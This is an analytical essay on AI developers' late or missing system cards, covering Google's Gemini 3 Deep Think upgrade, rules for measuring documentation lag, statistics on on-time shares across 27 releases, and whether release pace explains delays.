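A few weeks earlier, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had proposed a more general solution while discussing a Google release (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, 2026). Brown argued that developers wrote most safety frameworks before models could gain so much from additional computing, and that they should now measure what a model can do when someone spends, for example, $1,000 running it with good software. Under that standard, a Pro version would rarely need a card because the original tests would have covered it.

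Mowshowitz agreed that if outsiders can already build equally good software, the developer should have tested the model with such software from the start. But he thought the developer's software needed its own tests if it was appreciably better. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 well is much of the difficulty, so a company that packages this for its customers gives them something new.

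### Gemini 3 Deep Think: covered by earlier tests

Deep Think is Google's counterpart to the Pro versions, a mode that spends much more computing on hard problems. On 12 February 2026 Google released a new version to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan and let selected researchers and companies use it through the API. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* described the release as "a major upgrade". The accompanying document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), covers mathematics, programming, physics and chemistry, but not safety. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which Google compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November.

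The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. On 19 February, a week after the Deep Think upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro (Epoch AI, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*), which had a card. The Midas Project inferred from this sequence that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model, and that users had that model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

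Google's later descriptions largely support the inference. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* calls that model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now lists the February version under that name and describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Entirely new" may overstate the change, because the card describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google could say that the spokesperson meant this, but the answer would still mislead someone who wanted to know whether old tests applied.

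The ARC-AGI-2 scores help separate the effect of the new model from the effect of extra computation. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a November 2025 review, gives the score for the first Gemini 3 Deep Think and notes that this version cost 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro.

| Underlying model | Score without Deep Think | Score with Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 31.1% | 45.1% |
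| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Google's comparison of 31.1% with 84.6% changes both the model and the Deep Think setting. With Deep Think on in both cases, the score rose from 45.1% to 84.6%. With it off, the new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 46 points higher than the old one, and turning Deep Think on added only another 7.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model, and tests of the old model could not have measured it. Brown's argument was a respectable defence of Google when critics believed that only the amount of computing had changed, but it does not work when the model has changed too.

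According to Mowshowitz, Google corrected its first statement and then said that the increase in capability did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run additional tests anyway and would share them soon. In effect, Google argued that the update was too minor to require a new assessment.

Google's framework offers a basis for arguing that a small update needs no separate card. It sets alert thresholds somewhat below the capability levels that Google considers critical. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next round of tests will not reach the critical level. A small update to such a model can reasonably go without a new full assessment, and a brief note referring to the old card would be enough documentation.

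The Deep Think upgrade fits this description poorly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version in force that February, calls for a further risk assessment if a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". More than doubling the score on ARC-AGI-2, a leading reasoning test, looks like a material increase, though the test consists of abstract puzzles and doesn't measure danger. Gemini 3 Pro had also already passed the alert threshold for hacking, so no safety margin remained there. But the framework doesn't commit Google to publishing the assessment. If Google ran its additional tests before 12 February, as its second statement implies, it may have followed the framework without telling the public anything.

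The Gemini 3.1 Pro card eventually supplied results for Deep Think. Google DeepMind ran the full set of dangerous-capability tests with a focus on that mode, and the model reached none of the critical levels. Deep Think did considerably worse at hacking than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its cost, which supports the view that extra computing doesn't always add danger. On a set of AI research tasks, the model's average score was 1.27 times a human baseline, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of whether a model understands its own circumstances, which no earlier model had passed consistently. None of these results would have justified stopping the launch under Google's rules, but the update was more than minor on some of Google's own measures.

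Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised on 17 April, no longer requires a full assessment for a material gain in performance alone. Google must also believe that the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, and it may check this with lighter tests. The older version had included similar reasoning in its rationale, and Google did not connect the change to the Deep Think dispute. The added condition is sensible, since a model can get much better at puzzles without getting better at helping to make weapons. But outsiders can't learn what Google believes about its safety margin unless Google publishes it, whereas they can compare benchmark scores themselves. The revision also says that Google seeks to use appropriate amounts of computing in its tests, which is close to what Brown had asked for.

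### Do developers apply the exemptions consistently?

A developer with a real rule about which releases need a card should treat similar releases alike, but Google did not do this with Deep Think. It published a separate card for the August 2025 version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), where it explained that it had run full evaluations because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Deep Think scored 13.2 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025 and 10.9 points more than Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. The gap on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was much bigger in February, though the grading was different. It is hard to see why the February differences were not enough to trigger the framework if the August ones were exceptional.

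Google could point out that the August version had received its own special training, so nobody could have mistaken it for Gemini 2.5 Pro with more computing. That training does distinguish the August version from a pure computing setting, but not from the February version, whose underlying model had also changed. In November 2025, between the two releases, Google gave safety testers access to the first Gemini 3 Deep Think before subscribers got it, as it announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Google was then treating the mode as something that needed its own checks.

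OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.1 is also hard to fit to a rule. Two months earlier it had published a card for GPT-4.5, although the *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. OpenAI then chose GPT-4.1 to replace GPT-4.5 in the API. Size might explain the difference, since GPT-4.5 was an experiment with a very large model and GPT-4.1 was meant to be cheap, but OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 covered the whole line, including a nano version for developers that OpenAI described as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano. That card concentrated on the two main models and put evaluations of the others in an appendix. A few pages in the o3 card could have covered GPT-4.1 in the same way.

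The Pro versions fit the product-strategy explanation better. OpenAI has published no separate cards for them from o3-pro onwards, whether or not they led the industry, so the lack of one for GPT-5.4 Pro is not evidence that the company's priorities had changed that March. The biological tests in the GPT-5 card are the exception, and OpenAI gave a risk-related reason for them.

Cards would have been inconvenient for all these releases, but for ordinary reasons. An accurate Deep Think card on 12 February would have revealed Gemini 3.1 Pro a week before its launch. Mowshowitz guessed that a GPT-4.1 card would have taken staff time from the tests of o3. Repeating every test on a Pro version is expensive. There is little evidence that the companies used the exemptions to hide alarming results. The tests Google later published for the February Deep Think were fairly reassuring. The known weaknesses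 of GPT-4.1 are more worrying, but OpenAI itself published the low jailbreak score a month after release, and the problem Betley described arises only after further training. Google had also published a much more awkward finding in August 2025, that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some routes to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to reach an early alert threshold. Google could not yet say whether the model had reached the critical level.

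Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes complaining about the February release, was more worried about incentives. A company that publishes a worrying result gets criticized, but it may escape attention if it publishes nothing. Even Mahajan and the co-author, who followed AI safety closely, noticed the Pro versions' missing cards only after running the wrong model.

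## How to count late and missing cards across many releases

The late or missing system cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 became well known because people complained about them. Complaints can show that a developer was late at least once, but not how often, since people rarely complain about a card that came out on time. To measure frequency, an observer has to list all of a developer's releases, including those that drew no complaints, before looking for the cards.

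### The lag, missing cards and uncertain dates

The documentation lag of a release is a simple subtraction, in days:

documentation lag = date of the system card − date of release

Deep Research was released on 2 February and its card was published on 25 February, so the lag is 23 days. A card published on or before release day has a lag of zero or less and counts as on time.

If a release never got a card, there is no publication date from which to calculate its lag. Leaving such releases out would give a developer a better score for publishing nothing than for publishing late, so it is fairer to record them as "none by the date of observation". GPT-4.1 still had no card of its own on 5 December 2026, 600 days after release, so its lag is unknown but more than 600 days.

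An unknown date and a missing card need different entries. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI companies on how openly each reports changes to models already in use. When they could not inspect something, such as a Meta service open only to people on a waiting list, they recorded "unknown". When every company scored zero on a question, they searched archived pages and appendices for a counterexample. Anyone recording a card as missing should first search the same way, because the information may be in an appendix to another model's card, as with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

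An observer can often narrow down a date without finding it exactly. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 is dated 23 April 2026. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the testing group SecureBio was assessing pre-release versions of the model until 9 April. If OpenAI released the model no earlier than 9 April, the lag was at most 14 days. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 is dated 7 April 2026, and xAI wrote in it that the model was publicly available "as of writing". The card therefore did not precede the release, but it may have come out the same day or weeks later.

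### Choices that change the result

A model can have several release dates, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research did. Dates also differ between products and countries. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European software developers got access on the same day as American ones.

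For a count concerned with the public's exposure to risk, the clock should start on the first day any member of the public could use the model, whatever its label. A more lenient rule starts the clock at the full launch, when the developer drops the preview label or extends access to the wider group it had announced. A release restricted to selected organisations, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview, doesn't start the clock under either rule, because those organisations can ask the developer for test results before they agree to use the model, which an ordinary subscriber can't do. However, this exemption could let a developer keep a model restricted for a year without having to publish a card. Anthropic didn't use it that way with Mythos Preview, and its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covered the general and restricted forms together.

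The observer also has to decide which versions count as releases. OpenAI's release notes list many small changes, such as an update of 16 March 2026 that made GPT-5.3 Instant end fewer answers with a teaser. Counting each of these would fill the list with changes for which nobody expects a card. But some small updates matter for safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable, and in June it withdrew a new version of o4-mini after automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content.

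A workable rule is to count a release when a developer releases a new or retrained underlying model to the public and announces it as a new model or a major upgrade. The rule misses the GPT-4o update, which is a real drawback. It counts the February 2026 upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had a new underlying model, but leaves out OpenAI's Pro versions, which did not. OpenAI has since become more explicit about the Pro versions. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the company generally treats the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, and that it tested Pro separately where the extra computing could change the risks.

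You can't tell from a document's title alone whether to count it as a system card. Of eight recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, three are addenda and one is an update, and one addendum covers a model with a new name, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI published the GPT-5.2 card as *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* is also an addendum, but it has its own sections on biological risk, hacking and the model's ability to work unaided.

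Judging by content makes more sense. A dated document can count as a card if it is about the model and reports the result of at least one safety test of it. By this standard, the addenda count, as does Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was six pages long, but the overall risk rating OpenAI gave the day after it launched Deep Research does not. GPT-4.1 is a borderline case because on 14 May 2025 OpenAI directed readers to its new Safety Evaluations Hub for detailed results. A lenient observer could accept the hub as a card and record a lag of 30 days, but it is an overview of many models, so the stricter entry is "none".

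Recording only one date per release also makes a stub look the same as a full report. The Future of Life Institute counted about 31 pages in OpenAI's joint card for o3 and o4-mini, 16 of them on the most severe risks. It therefore helps to record a second date, the day results on dangerous capabilities first appeared. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second date would be later than the first.

Revisions make a card's date hard to trust. The formula should use the date of the first public version that meets the standard, and the observer should log later versions separately. The printed date may not show that a card has changed, as when xAI edited the Grok 4 card without announcing it. The safety framework that xAI (2025) published with that card helps date it, since both documents bear the same date.

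Automated monitoring catches changes of this kind but also many trivial ones. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026), from a service that watches companies' policy pages, lists eleven changes to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card between 9 July and 20 August 2026. Nearly all were new links to other OpenAI articles, and none altered the safety findings. The timeline began on 6 July, more than ten weeks after the date on the card, so it can't show when the card first appeared. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) reports 251 changed sentences in a single revision, almost all of them changes to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. The one useful addition was a change log, in which Anthropic recorded that it had revised a section on web-browsing tests on 10 July, four days before ConductAtlas detected the new version.

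Archived copies are a better way to date the first version. Abraham and Bucknall reconstructed earlier states of companies' pages from Internet Archive copies taken one, three, six and twelve months before scoring them. Four copies in a year are too few to measure a delay of a week. To do that, an observer needs the last copy without the card and the first copy with it, since the card appeared between the two.

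Even an exact lag is little evidence of which version of the model the developer tested. Of the nine companies in *Silent Updates*, only Anthropic named a fixed version that outsiders could access. Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some of the reported figures were the highest across several internal versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 card uses product-line names, while customers can select a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025. A card published on time may therefore describe a slightly different version from the one people are using.

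### Twenty-seven releases

The table applies these rules to releases from January 2025 to November 2026, as observed on 5 December 2026. A blank cell means that the date or lag is not established, not that the card was missing.

| Developer | Model | Public from | Card dated | Lag from first public access | Lag from full launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep Research | 2 Feb 2025 | 25 Feb 2025 | 23 | 0 |
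| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | none | over 600 | over 600 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | | | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | | | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 Mar 2026 | 5 Mar 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026 | 3 Sept 2026 | 0 | 0 |
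| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | | by 21 Nov 2026 | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | | with release | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | restricted only | 7 Apr 2026 | not counted | not counted |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | 0 or less | 0 or less |
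| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Sept 2026 | 22 Sept 2026 | | |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 | below 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | | |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 Feb 2026 | 19 Feb 2026, in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | 7 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 19 Feb 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | early Sept 2026 | | | |
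| Meta | Llama 4 | | by 9 Apr 2025 | | |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | early Sept 2026 | | | |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | 34 to 50 | 34 to 50 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | by 7 Apr 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 0 or more | |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | | | |

Several release days come from miclchen's list, which an AI model compiled and miclchen spot-checked. Anthropic stated in the Opus 4.1 addendum that it "accompanies the release", so no date is needed to determine the lag. Fable 5.1 counts as on time because Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of AI models' cards, lists it under September, which puts its release on September 1 or later. If that month is wrong, the entry is wrong too. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) also places the release in the first days of September, along with those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3.

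Many of the blanks result from how developers write dates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives one date for both the card and the model, "Published / Model Release: November 2025", so a delay of up to four weeks would not show. Anthropic (2026) likewise gives only months on its Transparency Hub, a web page with summaries of its models' cards. Opus 5.5 was released sometime in September and its card is dated 22 September, so the card could have come anywhere from 8 days before the release to 21 days after it. For other models, only an outsider's mention shows that a card existed by a certain day. Fortune (2025) mentioned Llama 4's safety report on 9 April 2025, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the GPT-6.2 card on 21 November.

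The sample isn't random, because it includes every well-known failure in the period but only the on-time releases with usable dates.

### Shares, medians and survival curves

The on-time share is the number of releases with a lag of zero or less divided by the number of releases with a known outcome. Excluding Mythos Preview, there are 26 releases, 11 of which have a known outcome. Six of those 11 (55%) were on time when lag is measured from first public access. The share is easy to understand, but it counts a week's delay and a card that never appeared as the same failure.

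The median is the middle lag when the releases are ordered from shortest lag to longest. It is more useful than an average because missing cards can go at the long end without an exact number. An average would require a number for GPT-4.1, and any number above 600 days would dominate the result. The median is zero for all 11 releases, because just over half of the cards were on time, and 23 days for the five late ones. A count should give both medians, because the overall one alone would make a developer that published most of its cards on time look perfect.

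A survival curve, a tool from medical research, shows what share of releases still lacks a card a given number of days after release. Of the 11 releases, 45% had no card at the end of release day. The curve falls to 36% after 7 days, 27% after 22 and 18% after 23. By day 50 Grok 4 has its card, and the curve stays at 9% because GPT-4.1 still has none.

The method is most useful when some releases are recent. Suppose there were a twelfth model, released ten days before the count and still without a card. An observer can't call the card permanently missing, but shouldn't drop the model either. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes the model for the ten days when a card could have been observed and then removes it. At each step, the observer multiplies the curve's previous value by the fraction of releases still under observation that remained without a card. With the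 twelfth model, the curve starts at 6 of 12, or 50%, after release day. One of the six missing cards appears on day 7, lowering the curve to 50% × 5/6, or about 42%. The new model leaves the count after day 10, and one of the four cards still missing appears on day 22, lowering the curve to 42% × 3/4, or about 31%.

None of these figures means much without its uncertainty. Suppose one developer was late with 2 cards in 5 releases and another with 6 in 15. Both were late 40% of the time, but there is much more evidence about the second developer. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, expresses the difference. For an observed share p among n releases, its two ends are

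(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.4 and n = 5, the interval runs from about 12% to 77%. With n = 15 it runs from about 20% to 64%. A developer whose true rate of lateness was one in eight could easily produce the shorter record, and so could one that was late three times out of four.

OpenAI's own record in the table is shorter, with two late cards among five known outcomes. An observer would need about 90 releases from one developer to estimate a 40% rate to within ten percentage points. That number is optimistic because the formula assumes that releases are independent. The same staff may work on several cards in a row, and one management decision can make them all late.

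### Does the clock change the order of developers?

| Developer | Known outcomes | On-time share from first public access | On-time share from full launch | Range if the unknowns went either way, first public access | Same range, full launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 33–100% | 33–100% |
| OpenAI | 5 of 10 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 30–80% | 40–90% |
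| Google DeepMind | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 20–60% | 40–80% |
| xAI | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0–67% | 0–67% |
| Meta | 0 of 2 | | | 0–100% | 0–100% |

Starting the count at full launch instead of first public access does not change the order of the four developers that have a share, but it raises OpenAI's share considerably and doubles Google's, because each had one famous delay that disappears under the later start. The treatment of missing cards matters about as much. Excluding GPT-4.1 would raise OpenAI's share, counted from first public access, from 60% to 75%.

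The developers' order depends on what counts as a release. If o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro count as releases without cards, OpenAI's share falls to 3 of 8 from first public access, slightly ahead of Google (38% to 33%), and to 4 of 8 from full launch, clearly behind Google (50% to 67%). If we instead exclude only the Deep Think upgrade, Google's share rises to 1 of 2 from first public access and 2 of 2 from full launch, and Google passes OpenAI on the full-launch clock.

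With so few releases, no ranking could be firm. Even the Wilson intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap: Anthropic's perfect score has an interval of 34% to 100%, and xAI's zero has one of 0% to 79%.

The unknown outcomes probably make the on-time shares too low. Reporters and critics recorded the exact dates of late cards because the lateness was news, but nobody was as careful to record the date of, for example, the Claude Opus 4.5 card. If all 15 unknown outcomes were on time, the share for the five developers together would be 21 of 26, or 81%, instead of 55%. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the lack of a recorded date doesn't prove that a card was on time, as the missing cards for OpenAI's Pro versions show.

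### What existing datasets record

GovAI's dataset is the best available list of releases. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026, an average of 94 per developer, which is about the number needed for a reasonably precise share. GovAI compiled it to find out how often companies delay models in Europe or withhold them, and found that they did so for 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases they found mainly to regulation. They also noted restricted releases such as Claude Mythos. The dataset has no xAI models, and GovAI's account of it doesn't cover system cards. Many of the 375 models are presumably minor versions that would need sorting under a release rule. Still, adding a column of card dates to this list would be far less work than compiling a new one.

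Free Systems has the opposite gap. It collects 28 cards from nine developers to help readers compare models, because, as Campsie and colleagues complain, companies often run different tests or different versions of the same test. For each model it lists details such as the card's length (28,000 words for GPT-6 Astra) but only one date, to the month, so readers can't use it to calculate the lag between a model's release and its card. A collection of cards also omits models that never had a card, however prominent, and GPT-4.1 is absent.

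Academic datasets mostly score what the documents contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found that more than 90% had the technical categories it looked for, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reports at release had become less frequent and less detailed over time. A card can score well on such measures and still be three months late. Content scores would be worth combining with data on lateness, because a developer under pressure to publish on release day might respond with a thinner card.

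Watchdog groups record timing, but usually as individual violations. For example, Gallagher, drawing on the Midas Project's Watchtower site, reports that xAI completed its safety framework six months after its own deadline. A list of violations leaves out the on-time cases needed to calculate an on-time share, so it can't show whether a company broke a commitment once in three releases or once in thirty.

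*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, is a better model, although it covers the training data summaries that the EU requires developers to publish, not system cards. It gives the number of missing documents next to the number assessed. If the two groups don't overlap, about a third of the summaries were missing. The lab also mentions that the summaries include a "date of market placement", which could fill some of the blank release dates for system cards.

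## Whether lateness follows the pace of releases

If system cards are late because their writers have too many models to document, developers that release models often should be late more often than those that release few, and each developer should be late more often in its busy months. The evidence on both points is thin, but most of it goes against this explanation. A fast release schedule may do more to shorten outside testers' time with a model before its public release than to delay the card, and the card's date doesn't show how long testers had.

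### Faster and slower developers

On 19 June 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models and products at a growing rate and that other developers weren't. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked this by counting each developer's major releases since the start of 2023. It counted 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google and 7 for Meta. In the year to June 2026 Anthropic made 6, roughly triple its earlier yearly rate, and OpenAI made 5, more than double its earlier rate. Google made 4. SwiftAlerts counted none for Meta that year, but it missed the company's Muse Spark.

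The count leaves out xAI, which made at least two releases in the same year, Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. The company may have released other versions in between, but it would have needed three more to overtake Google.

| Developer | Major releases, July 2025 to June 2026 | Average gap | Cards known to be on time since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 61 days | 3 of 3 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 73 days | 3 of 5 |
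| Google | 4 | 91 days | 2 of 4 |
| xAI | at least 2 | 183 days or less | 0 of 1 |

The last column measures lateness from first public access and fills two of the blanks in the table of 27 releases. One is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. The change log in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) lists corrections made that day to an earlier version of the card, so a card was almost certainly public by then. The other is Gemini 3 Pro. A reader who commented on a review by Zvi Mowshowitz said that its card came out with the model.

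Anthropic released models most often and has the best record, while xAI probably released them least often and has the worst. The full ranking of the four developers is the reverse of what the pace explanation predicts. That ranking is one of 24 possible orders, so it would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the on-time shares were exact, but they are far from exact because they rest on 13 cards, and xAI's position depends on one. Anthropic's record still shows that a developer can release a major model every two months and publish cards on time.

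A slow schedule doesn't guarantee good documentation either. SwiftAlerts found that Meta's output levelled off after Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta never published a technical report for that model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

The pace explanation could still hold if major releases are the wrong thing to count. GovAI's broader list has 375 models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years, while SwiftAlerts counts 39 from the same four companies in about three and a half. Staff also have to document the small models, or at least decide that they need no card. If Google releases many small models, its staff could be busier than Anthropic's even though Anthropic releases more flagships. A fair test would divide each developer's releases by the number of people who write and check its cards, but outsiders don't have that figure.

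Research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives some indirect support to the idea that documentation habits depend on the developer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that whether a card included safety terms had more to do with who developed the model than with how popular it was. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough the documentation was. However, the paper measured what cards contain, not when they came out or how busy their writers were.

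### The same developer in busy and quiet periods

Flagship releases have become much more frequent across the industry. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted releases from seven developers and found an average gap of 29 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025. The first half of 2026 had 23 releases, or about one every eight days.

If the pace of releases were the main cause of lateness, cards should have become later over this period, but the known cases suggest the opposite. The four releases with a known outcome from January to July 2025 all had late or missing cards. Of the eight since November 2025, only the Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade had a late card, by a week. The sample is biased towards well-known failures, but a well-known failure in 2026 would have been included just as those in 2025 were.

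The closest comparison is between two Google models. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after release in spring 2025, and the longer report took about three months. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reader who commented on Mowshowitz's review wrote that Google provided both the card and the safety results with the public release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is dated only "November 2025", which is too imprecise to confirm that it came out on release day.

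The November report also contains the kind of result that critics had found lacking in the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older set of hacking tests, but it did not solve any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google also reported that the model's answers on chemical and biological weapons were mostly accurate but lacked the detail an attacker with modest resources would need.

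A lighter workload doesn't seem to explain the improvement. By SwiftAlerts' count, Google's release pace was nearly flat through 2025 and picked up in 2026. Google published the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro on release day in February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro.

Several other things changed between March and November 2025. Reporters criticized the missing card in April, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust in August, and Google revised its safety framework in September. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes a risk assessment for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model", and under that wording an "experimental" label would be a poor reason to delay the tests.

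Legal duties were approaching too. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models came into force in August 2025, though GovAI points out that they became enforceable only a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind and four other developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines neared in the US and the EU. That finding concerns frameworks, but the same deadlines gave Google a reason to publish cards on time. With so many changes in eight months, outsiders cannot tell which mattered most. But all of them affected how much Google stood to lose by publishing late, without reducing the work of writing a card.

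OpenAI's record is similar. Between May 2024 and April 2025, it published the GPT-4o card after a long delay and the Deep Research card after a shorter one, and it released GPT-4.1 without a card. It then more than doubled its pace of releases, and it published the cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra on release day.

GPT-4.1 best fits the pace explanation, because OpenAI released o3 two days later. Two launches in one week could easily overload a small team. Launches this close together may therefore explain an individual late or missing card, even though the number of releases in a year doesn't. However, OpenAI chose both dates and had plenty of time to catch up afterwards.

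### Less time for outside testers

A developer in a hurry saves little time by leaving out the card, because testing a model properly takes much longer than writing up the results. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that developers recoup much of the cost of training in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money. Ball was complaining about delays caused by the US government, but a week of extra testing costs the same. A developer under this financial pressure could therefore test for less time and still publish its card on release day.

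Outsiders can see part of this in the access that developers give independent testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Most of the times in the table come from miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and testers' reports.

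| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
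| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these tests lasted 20 business days. The GPT-5 test came closest. METR received a first version on 10 July, 20 business days before the launch, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given outside testers much more access than usual, which helped METR evaluate GPT-5 more meaningfully than earlier models.

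OpenAI's figures don't show that faster releases meant shorter tests. METR's testing time rose from six days to three weeks while the company was speeding up, then fell to two weeks. Anthropic's figures fit that idea better. The British institute had about a week with each of two models in autumn 2025, but three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic releases models the fastest and has the best record of publishing cards on time, but it also has some of the shortest documented tests. Openness may partly explain this, because miclchen could list only tests whose length somebody had disclosed, which leaves out any short tests that a developer kept quiet about.

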